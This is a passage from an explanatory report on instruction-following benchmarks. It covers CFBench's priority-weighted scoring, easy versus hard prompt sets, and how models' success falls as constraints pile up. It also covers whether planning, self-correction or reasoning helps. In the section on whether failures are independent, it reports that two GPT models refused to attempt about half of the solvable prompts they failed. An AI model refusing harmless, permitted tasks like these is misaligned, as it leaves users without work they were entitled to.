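| What the email misses | Share of constraints met | Strict measure | Priority score | Priority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | Pass |
| The sentence count | 0.8 | 0 | 0.83 | Pass |
| The sentence count and the ban on "urgent" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.67 | Fail |
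| The date | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Fail |

The emails in the second and fourth rows show why the rule is needed. They have the same per-constraint rate and the same strict result, but the supplier can act on only one of them.

Under this rule, an answer with q secondary requirements can miss fewer than 0.4q of them and still pass. That allows no misses with one or two secondary requirements, one miss with three to five, and two with six or seven. Two misses out of five fail because they leave A at exactly 0.6 and the score at exactly 0.8, and the score must be above 0.8.

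So PSR is more lenient than the strict measure only on prompts with at least three secondary requirements. CFBench's prompts average only about 2.4, so the two measures probably give the same result on many of them. The longer sample prompt about the Trump shooting has six secondary requirements, so an answer that gets only the number of sentences wrong would score 0.92 and pass.

PSR can never be lower than the all-constraints rate, because an answer that meets every constraint meets all the primary requirements and has an A of 1, so it passes. (With no secondary requirements, A would be zero divided by zero, and the evaluator has to set it to 1.) PSR can, however, be higher or lower than the per-constraint rate. If every answer to a hundred prompts like the office manager's missed only the sentence count, the per-constraint rate would be 80% and PSR would be 100%. If they all missed only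 the date instead, the per-constraint rate would still be 80%, but PSR would be 0%.

### What the priority rule gets wrong

An extra constraint can make a prompt easier to pass, which can never happen on the strict measure. If the office manager had not banned the word "urgent", the prompt would have two secondary requirements. The same six-sentence email would meet one of them, score 0.75 and fail. Adding the ban, which the email satisfies, turns the fail into a pass.

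In CFBench, Zhang and colleagues examined what influenced the scores of five leading models. The number of constraints had the largest effect on the all-constraints rate but a less consistent effect on PSR. They conclude that users become more tolerant of secondary misses when there are many constraints. But PSR's rule would tend to produce this pattern whatever users felt, because it allows more misses when a prompt has more secondary requirements.

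The 0.8 threshold also matters a lot for short prompts. Zhang and colleagues based it on average satisfaction in feedback from several users. If it were 0.7, an answer could miss one of two secondary requirements and still pass, and CFBench probably has many prompts with exactly two secondary requirements.

The rule depends even more on the annotators' labels. If an annotator labels a formal tone essential to a business email, an informal email's score drops from 0.83 to 0. Three annotators reviewed CFBench's prompts, answers and scoring criteria and agreed 94% of the time, but that figure doesn't separately measure agreement on the priority labels.

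Some newer benchmarks keep the condition on essential requirements but drop the pass mark. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on banking tasks, gives each criterion a weight. In its single-turn tasks, an answer that misses a mandatory criterion scores 0, and any other answer scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. If the date and order number had a weight of 3 each and the other constraints a weight of 1, the six-sentence email would score 8/9, or 0.89. If it also used "urgent", its score would fall to 0.78, whereas with the pass mark it would go from a pass to a fail.

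*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) uses a similar rule for 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an offer to buy a company. An answer scores 0 if it misses any mandatory criterion. Otherwise it earns credit for the other criteria it meets. The mandatory criteria test whether the model recognized the real problem, which the prompt does not state. Answers that failed them still met roughly half of the other criteria, so a plain per-constraint rate would have given them substantial credit.

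With a graded score, the average no longer shows how many answers were acceptable. The best model on KWBench, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 22.6%, which could come from a few excellent answers or from many that barely qualified. Maloo therefore also reports the share of tasks on which the model met every mandatory criterion, which was 27.9%.

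## How do strict and user-weighted scores differ on easy and hard prompts?

CFBench reports a strict and a priority-weighted score for the same answers, separately for 500 easy and 500 hard prompts. For the best models, the two scores differ by about two points on the easy prompts and about 15 on the hard ones.

### How CFBench separates easy prompts from hard ones

Zhang and colleagues divided the prompts by a vote of human experts and ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt counted as hard if several models did badly on it by PSR and the experts confirmed that people would find it difficult too. "Hard" therefore means, in part, that models of 2024 failed the prompt. It doesn't mean that the prompt has some fixed number of constraints, although hard prompts do have more of them:

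| Average per prompt | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 3.59 | 4.89 |
| Different types of constraint | 2.83 | 3.58 |
| Primary requirements | 1.69 | 1.98 |
| Secondary requirements | 1.90 | 2.91 |

The mix of constraints also differs. The hard set has 61% more numerical constraints than the easy set (345 against 214) and 52% more contradictory ones (137 against 90), but only 26% more content constraints. Some of the difficulty may come from the numerical and contradictory constraints rather than from the longer lists.

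The vote also makes comparisons between models less fair. A model whose own failures helped define the hard set will score lower on it than on equally difficult prompts chosen another way. The three newest models in CFBench's results (o1-preview, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) came out after the benchmark's first version, so they presumably weren't part of the vote. Their all-constraints rates fall by 34 to 38 points between the easy and hard sets, while those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall by 43 and 44. The newer models may be better at hard prompts, but the vote could produce the same pattern.

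### Results for models of 2024 and early 2025

The table gives selected results in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Easy: per-constraint | Easy: all-constraints | Easy: PSR | Hard: per-constraint | Hard: all-constraints | Hard: PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.0 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 85.6 | 52.4 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.8 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 83.1 | 46.0 | 61.6 |
| o1-preview | 92.6 | 80.6 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 46.2 | 59.2 |
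| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 81.6 | 43.8 | 58.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.3 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 79.9 | 40.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 92.4 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 78.3 | 37.0 | 51.8 |
| ERNIE-4-Turbo | 93.0 | 79.0 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 33.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.0 | 42.2 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 17.8 | 33.0 |

Three models in the paper's table have a higher PSR on the hard set than GPT-4o, although the text gives GPT-4o's 58.2% as the highest. Zhang and colleagues probably added those models later without changing the text. Llama-3-70B scores low partly because the prompts are in Chinese, which it doesn't primarily support. None of these models is newer than January 2025, and current ones would probably do considerably better.

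When PSR replaces the strict measure, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o each gain 2.0 points on the easy set. On the hard set, DeepSeek-R1 gains 14.8 points and GPT-4o gains 14.4. DeepSeek-R1's gains come from 10 easy prompts and 74 hard ones where the answer missed a secondary requirement but still passed under PSR.

The gap widens on hard prompts because models fail the strict measure more often and PSR passes a larger share of those failures. DeepSeek-R1 failed the strict measure on 63 easy prompts and 238 hard ones, and PSR passed 16% of the easy failures and 31% of the hard ones. CFBench's rule allows a missed requirement only on prompts with at least three secondary requirements, and prompts average 1.9 of these in the easy set and 2.9 in the hard set. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share that PSR passes rises only from 24% to 26%, so its gap widens almost entirely because it fails more often.

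On the hard set, DeepSeek-R1 missed 14.4% of constraints on average. All of those misses were in the 238 answers (47.6%) that failed the strict measure, so the average failing answer missed about 30% of its constraints, or one or two of them. Even so, 164 of the 238 also failed PSR, because they missed either a primary requirement or too many secondary ones. CFBench's scores don't separate the two cases.

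Rankings sometimes change between the two measures. On the hard set, o1-preview leads DeepSeek-V3 by 0.2 points on the all-constraints rate, a difference of one prompt, but trails it by 2.4 points on PSR. The change is clearer between GPT-4-Turbo and Baidu's ERNIE-4-Turbo, with GPT-4-Turbo 3.8 points ahead on the all-constraints rate and 1.4 points behind on PSR. Evidently, more of ERNIE-4-Turbo's failures were minor, judging by the annotators' labels. But with 500 prompts, chance alone can move a score in this range by about four points either way, so neither model is clearly better.

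Zhang and colleagues note that the per-constraint rate is more useful for comparing weak models, while the strict measure and PSR are more useful for strong ones. On the hard set, DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4o by 4.0 points on the per-constraint rate, 8.6 on the strict measure and 9.0 on PSR. Weak models score too low on the strict measure for it to separate them well. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B fully satisfied 9.6% and 9.4% of the hard prompts, although the larger model met four percentage points more of the individual constraints.

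### Do users tolerate more misses in a long list?

CFBench's scoring rule alone could produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues attribute to users tolerating minor misses in long lists of constraints. They also found that PSR depends more on the number of primary requirements than on the total number of constraints.

A simple calculation shows how much of both findings the rule can explain. Suppose that a model has an 85% chance of meeting each constraint, that its misses are independent, and that every prompt has two primary requirements. Only the number of secondary requirements changes:

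| Secondary requirements | All-constraints rate | PSR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | 44% | 68% |
| 4 | 38% | 64% |
| 5 | 32% | 60% |
| 6 | 27% | 69% |

The strict score falls steadily, but PSR falls, rises, falls and rises again because the rule allows one missed secondary requirement out of three and two out of six. If the number of secondary requirements stays at three while the number of primary ones rises from one to four, PSR falls steadily from 80% to 49%. The rule therefore reproduces both of the paper's findings without involving any users.

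The result depends on the annotators' labels, the pass mark, and the weight given to primary requirements, which is half of the score. If that weight had been 0.7 with the same pass mark, an answer would have needed to meet only a little over a third of the secondary requirements, and an email that met one of its two would have passed.

Zhang and colleagues based the pass mark on user feedback, but they don't say how many users there were. They also don't say whether satisfaction varied with the length of the list, which the claim about tolerance depends on.

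The closest the paper comes to testing PSR, the user-weighted score, is a comparison with three experts. PSR agreed with the experts about equally well on easy prompts (a kappa of 0.76) and hard ones (0.77), which is mildly reassuring because PSR differs most from the strict score on hard prompts. But the test was small, using only 100 answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On the full benchmark, that model's PSR and strict score differ by 5.8 points on the easy set and 16.4 on the hard set. If the sample was half easy and half hard, the two measures would have disagreed on about 11 answers. The paper also gives no kappa for the strict score, so it is unclear whether PSR matches the experts any better.

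The U-Define study of planning tools gives a reason to separate primary from secondary requirements, but it does not show that a second or third minor miss bothers people less when the list of requirements is longer. Researchers could test this by showing users answers to short and long prompts, each with the same number of minor misses, and asking whether they would accept them.

A benchmark could also avoid the pass mark by reporting the share of answers that meet every primary requirement, as Maloo did with the mandatory criteria in KWBench. That share would be the upper limit of PSR at any pass mark, and the all-constraints rate would be the lower limit.

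### Other ways to weight constraints

For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion points according to its importance, with negative points for things an answer should not do. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

For the office manager's email, an evaluator might give 8 points each for the date and the order number, 3 for the formal tone, and 2 each for the sentence count and the ban on "urgent". The six-sentence email would score 21 out of 23, or 91%. An email without the order number would score 65%, but 0 under PSR. The evaluator could also deduct 6 points for an invented reason, so the email about the warehouse fire would drop from 100% to 74%. Under CFBench, the fire could lower the score only if the prompt had banned invented reasons.

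Points can give one requirement four times the weight of another, but someone has to choose those weights. They also let an answer make up for a serious omission with several small successes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* reports that GPT-5 scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset of HealthBench. That score is the average share of points earned, not the share of answers that were good enough for a patient.

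*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the average of CFBench's per-constraint rate, all-constraints rate and PSR. DeepSeek-R1 would get 68.4% on the hard set by this method, but that is not the percentage of constraints or prompts it satisfied. The average also puts DeepSeek-V3 1.3 points ahead of o1-preview, which hides the fact that the individual scores rank the two models differently.

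Weighting criteria by importance has not become standard. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026) reports two scores for AdvancedIF: the share of answers that meet every criterion and the share of criteria met across all answers. Neither score gives more weight to an essential criterion than to a minor one.

### Other ways to grade difficulty

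CFBench's hard set depends on which models voted in 2024. Other benchmarks define difficulty by how they build the prompt, which makes it easier to identify how easy and hard prompts differ.

FollowBench, which researchers still use in 2026, has five levels, each adding one constraint to the prompt. The exception is constraints that ask the model to follow a pattern in examples, where each higher level adds another misleading example instead. In the 2023 results from Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4-Preview-1106 met 84.7% of constraints at level 1 and 72.3% at level 5, a drop of 12.4 points. The strict rate, which counts a prompt only if the model meets all its constraints, fell by 22.8 points, from 84.7% to 61.9%. The two rates are equal at level 1 because each prompt has only one added constraint. The strict rate rose between levels 3 and 4, from 70.8% to 73.9%.

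Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MulDimIF*, raise the number and the variety of constraints together. They sort constraints into four categories (content, format, language and length) and define four levels:

| Level | Categories in the prompt | Constraints | Average score of 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1–2 | 80.8% |
| II | 2 | 2–4 | 62.7% |
| III | 3 | 3–6 | 49.7% |
| IV | 4 | 4–8 | 36.8% |

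Each level has 300 test prompts, and programs check the answers. The scores appear to be the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint, since they are well below the models' scores for individual categories. The levels overlap in how many constraints they allow, so a prompt with four constraints could be at level II, III or IV. The averages therefore can't show whether the number or the variety of constraints lowers scores more.

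The models, which range from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Qwen3, rank differently at the easiest level (I) and the hardest (IV). Qwen3-14B without its reasoning mode had the highest score at level I, 88.0%, but fell to 33.7% at level IV. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.7% at level I and had the highest score at level IV, 55.0%.

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EIFBENCH*, go much further. Their 1,000 prompts, mostly in Chinese, contain an average of 8.24 tasks and 74.01 constraints, and none has fewer than 41 constraints. Few people type prompts like that, but a company's standing instructions to an AI agent could plausibly grow to that length. GPT-4o judges the answers, and the paper reports results at three sizes. On prompts based on conversations between two people, DeepSeek-R1 met 79.1% of individual constraints and every constraint in 34.9% of tasks. (The paper's printed formula for the score by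 task also divides by the number of constraints. That would cap the score at around 11%, so the published figures must leave this step out.)

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each met every constraint on two of the 450 prompts (0.44%), GPT-4o did so on one, and the other models on none. The strict measure therefore gives almost no information about which of these models is better. Scoring by task is a workable compromise, because a user can often use one finished task even if another has gone wrong. It needs no priority labels, but it counts every task equally and fails a task for a single missed constraint.

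OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, describes the company's own instruction-following test, which it based on feedback from developers. The test has six categories, such as format, things to avoid and steps to follow in order, each with easy, medium and hard prompts. OpenAI published only the hard scores and did not explain how it graded difficulty or combined the verdicts. On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 scored 49.1% and GPT-4o 29.2%, a difference of 19.9 points. On IFEval they were only 6.4 points apart, at 87.4% and 81.0%.

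Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported scores of 64.0% for GPT-5 and 65.8% for the smaller GPT-5 mini on the same hard prompts, which OpenAI drew from developers' work. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 47.4%, slightly below GPT-4.1. But on COLLIE, a public test of writing text under constraints, o3 scored 98.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 65.8%. A model can therefore satisfy nearly all constraints of one difficult kind and still miss more than half of OpenAI's hard prompts.

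## How many constraints can a model satisfy at once, and does extra effort help?

A model that meets almost any single constraint can still fail most long prompts, because the chances multiply. Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability p, and missing one constraint makes it no more or less likely to miss another. It then meets all k constraints with probability pᵏ:

| Chance of meeting one constraint (p) | Chance of meeting all five in the office manager's prompt | Number of constraints at which the chance of meeting all falls below one half |
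|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 69 |

Small increases in p matter a lot when p is already high. A model that misses 5% of constraints fails more often than it succeeds once a prompt has 14 constraints, while a model that misses 1% reaches that point at 69.

The formula assumes that p stays the same as prompts get longer and that misses are independent. In tests of real models, p falls as constraints accumulate, and misses are only roughly independent.

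### From one constraint to 12

Vasileva built a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation to measure both effects. It has 36 types of constraint, all of which a verifier can check. In one sample prompt, the model must write a short essay about renewable energy under four constraints: avoid the letter "e", write three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no word longer than eight letters, and include the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

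A program wrote the prompts by drawing up to 12 constraint types at random, filling in the details and shuffling the order. It threw out any set that no answer could satisfy, which removed about a third of the sets with four constraints and 98% of those with 12. Without this filter, a benchmark would partly measure how models handle contradictions. The pool of 22 constraints in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), for example, includes both a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150.

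Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.5, answered 4,527 prompts. That gave 369,753 checks, of which 55,645 were on deliberately impossible prompts that the rates below leave out. The average per-constraint rate closely followed a simple formula:

rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

With each added constraint, the rate drops to 92.2% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to 12 were off by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The strict rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with 12.

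The table shows per-constraint rates for seven of the models. The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which the model met all of them on fewer than half of the prompts.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
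| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 51.2% | 23.3% | 15.3% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction-following breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but that number depends heavily on which constraints the prompt contains. Models avoided a given word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, but they succeeded only 22% of the time when a text had to state its own word count correctly. The office manager's date and order number are closer to the easy end, so models could probably handle more constraints like those.

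Passing half the time is also a low standard for reliability. If a user wants nine answers in ten to meet every constraint, 13 of the 15 models fall short with a single constraint from this pool. Vasileva's estimate that GPT-5.5 could reach that standard with about six constraints can't be right, because the model's per-constraint rate at six was 85.8%, and the strict rate can't exceed the per-constraint rate when every prompt has the same number of constraints.

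### Are the failures independent?

On prompts with eight constraints, the 15 models together met 40.7% of individual constraints and met all eight on 5.7% of prompts. If misses were independent, they would have met all eight on less than 0.1% of prompts (0.407⁸).

Differences between models explain part of this gap. GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of constraints at this length, which gives it a 17% chance (0.802⁸) of meeting all eight if constraints are independent. Kimi K2.6 met 14.7%, which gives it practically no chance. Averaging the two models' rates before taking the eighth power gives a much lower estimate than taking the eighth power of each rate and then averaging. Applying the formula to each of the 15 models separately gives an average of about 1.5%.

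That still leaves most of the 5.7% unexplained, so each model's successes must cluster in some of its answers. Differences in difficulty between constraint types can't explain much of this clustering, because prompts with randomly drawn constraints tend to include both easy and hard ones.

Vasileva measured the clustering with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no results. It is 0 if two constraints fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average over 601 pairs of constraints was 0.067, and the highest values were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. The coefficient was 0.501 between a sentence count and a constraint that the sentences' first letters spell a given word, since an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

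Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent, but even an average correlation of 0.067 matters because eight constraints make 28 pairs. In a simple model where every pair has that correlation, the expected share of prompts passed is about 2.7%, compared with 1.5% if failures were independent.

Answers that fail as a whole probably account for much of the rest. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost equal strict and per-constraint rates, which Vasileva attributes to missing answer tags. One missing tag could make an answer fail many constraints at once. If nearly all of Gemini's answers to eight-constraint prompts either passed every constraint or failed every constraint, Gemini alone could raise the average by up to two percentage points.

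Refusals have a similar effect. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the solvable prompts they failed, while Llama models refused fewer than 1% of theirs.

The phi coefficient also doesn't show whether adding one constraint makes another harder to meet, because it compares results only on prompts that contain both. The falling per-constraint rate shows that constraints do get harder to meet when combined. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints that appeared alone. At that rate, it would have met all seven constraints on 89% of seven-constraint prompts. Instead, its per-constraint rate fell to 83.8%, and it passed fewer than half of those prompts. Vasileva attributes the collapse mainly to the multiplication of per-constraint rates, but for the strongest model, most of the loss comes from the drop in the per-constraint rate itself.

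Some of the measured decline may come from errors in the verifiers. In an audit, Vasileva found that the program that splits text into sentences made mistakes when an essay contained tables, lists or JSON. A prompt with many constraints is more likely to require both a table and an exact number of sentences. Vasileva fixed the problem in six verifiers, but the one for the basic sentence count isn't listed among them. Models always met that constraint when it appeared alone and met it 54% of the time overall.

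In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested the multiplication formula another way. They took 216 requests from IFEval and added from one to ten compatible constraints to each, varying the number of constraints while keeping the request the same. They tried to predict the strict rates of six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

When Harada and colleagues multiplied the rates for constraints that appeared alone, their predictions for ten-constraint prompts were off by 34 percentage points on average. Using rates measured in ten-constraint prompts cut the error to two points. So multiplication works fairly well, but only with rates measured in prompts with the same number of constraints. It also fits Vasileva's results better than it may seem to, with an error of only about four points (1.5% against 5.7%) when applied to each model. An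 error that size matters much more when a model passes hardly any prompts than when it passes most of them.

Harada and colleagues also found a case in which constraints clearly affected each other. In a set of programming tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines of code within a length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule. With five other rules in the prompt, its rate fell to 20%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 97% to 2%. One of the other rules was to include a standard licence notice, which may have caused the drop by adding long lines. The share of programs that worked correctly stayed fairly stable as the number of rules grew.

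A benchmark that uses a judge model can hide much of the decline. With five constraints, 57.4% of answers met all of them according to verifiers, and 81.5% according to GPT-4o as judge. With ten constraints, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. Extrapolating from prompts with few constraints is also risky. When Harada and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on prompts with up to five constraints, its predictions for ten were off by an average of 15 points. With data on up to nine constraints, the error was three points.

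### How models manage hundreds of keywords

The limit seems far higher in other tests. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write business reports that included a list of exact words. Their benchmark, IFScale, uses lists of 10 to 500 keywords taken from American companies' annual filings. Each model writes five reports at each list length, and a program searches each report for the keywords.

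Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the longest list, including 68.9% of the 500 keywords. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were almost perfect up to about 150 keywords and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined more steadily, to 48.9%. Llama 4 Scout fell to 54.4% at 50 keywords and 6.7% at 500. On long lists, most errors were missing keywords, and models seldom used the wrong form of a word, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

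These are per-constraint rates, so a strict score that required every keyword would be much lower. With 50 keywords, Gemini 2.5 Pro included 99.6% of them, missing one word out of 250 across five reports, so four of the five reports were complete. With 100 keywords it missed a total of eight words across five reports, and with 500 it missed about 155 words in each report.

Newer models do much better. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Current models included all 500 keywords, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the keywords in tests of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude 4.7 Opus included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro included just over half at 2,000.

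The same GPT-5.5 failed more than half of the prompts with seven mixed constraints. Keywords are easier for several reasons:

- A model can deal with each keyword once. After it has written "revenue", nothing it adds later can undo that. A limit on the number of words stays open until the answer ends, and any sentence can break it.
- Keywords rarely get in each other's way. In a mixed prompt, a model that adds a sentence to fit in a required word may spoil the sentence count.
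- IFScale gives credit for each word. A 5,000-keyword report with 99% of its words still lacks 50 of them and would fail a strict test.
- Jaroslawicz and colleagues sent a prompt again if the model refused or wrote an incoherent report, so those failures don't lower the score. In Vasileva's test, refusals count.

Arize concludes that developers can now give AI agents files containing thousands of instructions, but notes that keywords are only a proxy for other instructions. Results on mixed constraints suggest that keywords are a poor proxy. According to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on 10 to 160 program-checked rules of several kinds and found that, with 80 rules, almost every answer from each model broke at least one.

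Kutomanov tried to define a single unit for the load that constraints place on a model. Each constraint was a rule to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so all rules were equally difficult and none affected the others. Over 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini made 95% of replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules. That limit fell to about 18 rules when the text contained as many words to replace as possible. The load therefore depends on both the number of rules and how often they apply.

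Vasileva notes that a limit of five or six is close to estimates of human working memory, such as the psychologist George Miller's seven items, plus or minus two. Kutomanov's result makes the similarity look like a coincidence, because GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5, can handle dozens of constraints if they are simple enough.

### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva also tested whether models do better with extra effort, trying each of three methods on three models.

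Asking models to plan before answering made no difference compared with a control group that had the same output allowance but no plan. With k constraints, the per-constraint rate followed 90.2% × 0.952^(k−1) with a plan and 93.0% × 0.948^(k−1) without one, and both formulas give 64% at eight constraints. Two of the three models wrote a plan every time and the third did so 56% of the time, so the result isn't simply due to models skipping the plan.

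Some models did much better with a higher output limit. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) to 16,384, and DeepSeek V4 Pro first fell below half at five constraints instead of three. Both models write long reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes ran out of tokens under the lower limit. The higher limit let them finish, so the gains don't show that they became better at following constraints. The other 14 models had the lower limit in the main test, so some of them might also have ranked higher with more tokens.

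To test self-correction, each model received its own answer with a request to check and revise it. The strict rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus. Some of DeepSeek's gain may come from answers that lacked tags the first time. The comparison is also approximate because a few second attempts produced no answer.

The third method gave a model five attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any attempt met every constraint. If the attempts were independent, a model with a one-in-three chance of passing on each attempt would pass 87% of prompts (1 − (2/3)⁵), a gain of about 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 24 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 22 each for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus. The five answers almost always had different wording, but a model that failed a prompt once was likely to fail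 it again.

Self-correction and repeated attempts each let models handle one or two more constraints. But if a model makes five attempts, someone still has to find the successful one. A program can check word counts, but the office manager would have to read all five emails to see which had the right tone.

A simpler method is to repeat the constraints. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which models had to meet IFEval's format constraints while doing harder tasks, such as arithmetic or retelling a long text. Repeating the constraint at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%. That suggests some misses happen because a model loses track of a constraint it could easily meet.

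### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Harada and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3, and that o3-mini did better than GPT-4o and scored highest at its "high" effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 went through the constraints one by one in its written reasoning. But o3-mini and GPT-4o are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap between them.

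Jaroslawicz and colleagues ran some models at two settings, which makes for a fairer comparison. The table gives the share of keywords included:

| Model and setting | 100 keywords | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 98.4% | 91.8% | 51.6% |
| o3, high effort | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4, no reasoning | 94.6% | 67.9% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 81.8% | 81.5% | 52.1% |
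| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 94.8% | 80.0% | 39.9% |

More reasoning helped o3 and Claude Opus 4 on long lists but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Each figure is based on only five reports, so gaps of a few points mean little. Claude Opus 4's low score at 100 keywords with reasoning probably comes from one very bad report, since the standard deviation there was about 32 points. At 250 keywords, o3 took an average of 220 seconds per report at high effort, compared with 66 at medium effort.

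o3's reports became less coherent as the lists grew. At 500 keywords it wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. Grok 3, which was not using a reasoning mode, wrote reports of similar length that remained coherent, and it included 61.9% of the keywords, almost as many as o3.

Reasoning can also leave too little room for the answer. When Arize gave Gemini 3.1 Pro more than 5,000 keywords, the model sometimes used up its entire output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

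A model can fail to satisfy even a single constraint when it reasons carefully. One of Vasileva's prompts asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote a draft, counted the words, noticed mistakes and revised. The sentences in its final answer had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so the first and last differed by one word, as did the second and sixth.

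Constraints on the reasoning itself are a separate problem. *ReasonIF* (2025) gives models 300 questions, each with a rule for the reasoning, such as a word limit or a required language. According to the paper's full title, large reasoning models "fail to follow instructions during reasoning". These failures matter mainly to developers who rely on the reasoning text, since most users only see or care about the final answer.

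### Adding constraints to make the others easier

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, try to improve the prompt by adding instructions to it. If a prompt asks for a text that is both "comprehensive" and under 200 words, their method might add an instruction to use short sections with bullet points for the key details. They call this a "bridge constraint", and the method generates such constraints automatically:

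1. A language model splits the prompt into separate constraints.
2. The model being tested writes 11 draft answers.
3. For each pair of constraints, the method calculates how much less often the drafts meet the second one when they meet the first.
4. An algorithm links the constraints and the request in a tree that keeps these losses as small as possible.
5. For linked constraints that interfere with each other, or that seem unrelated, the model writes a bridge and adds it to the prompt.

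Zhao and colleagues' method uses a bridge to connect unrelated constraints because they think a model may overlook a constraint that has no connection to the rest. Across three benchmarks, including IFEval and FollowBench, the method led to 39% fewer violations than an ordinary prompt and 27.7% fewer than asking the model to reason step by step. The tested models were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

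A 39% cut in violations would raise a model that met 90% of constraints to about 94%. By the formula at the start of this section, its chance of meeting them all would then fall below one half at 12 constraints instead of seven. This assumes the same improvement however many constraints a prompt has, which may not hold, since IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and FollowBench adds at most five.

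The method is based on the premise that constraints interfere with one another, while Vasileva found little sign that particular pairs do. Both may be right about their own material, since Vasileva's prompts contain only constraints that programs can check, and the filter removed pairs that could not go together. Constraints that can both be met may still make each other harder to meet, as when an answer must be comprehensive in 200 words. With only 11 drafts, the method's estimates for each pair must be rough, and some of the improvement may come simply from mentioning the constraints a second time. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model writes all the drafts before it starts on the answer.

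## Which types of constraint do current models fail most?

Models do worst on constraints that set an exact number of words or characters, or that apply to every word of an answer. They do best on constraints about a single word, so the ban on "urgent" is among the conditions in the office manager's prompt that they are least likely to break. They usually keep to the five-sentence limit when it is the only constraint, but break it much more often when it is combined with others.

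### Where the benchmarks agree

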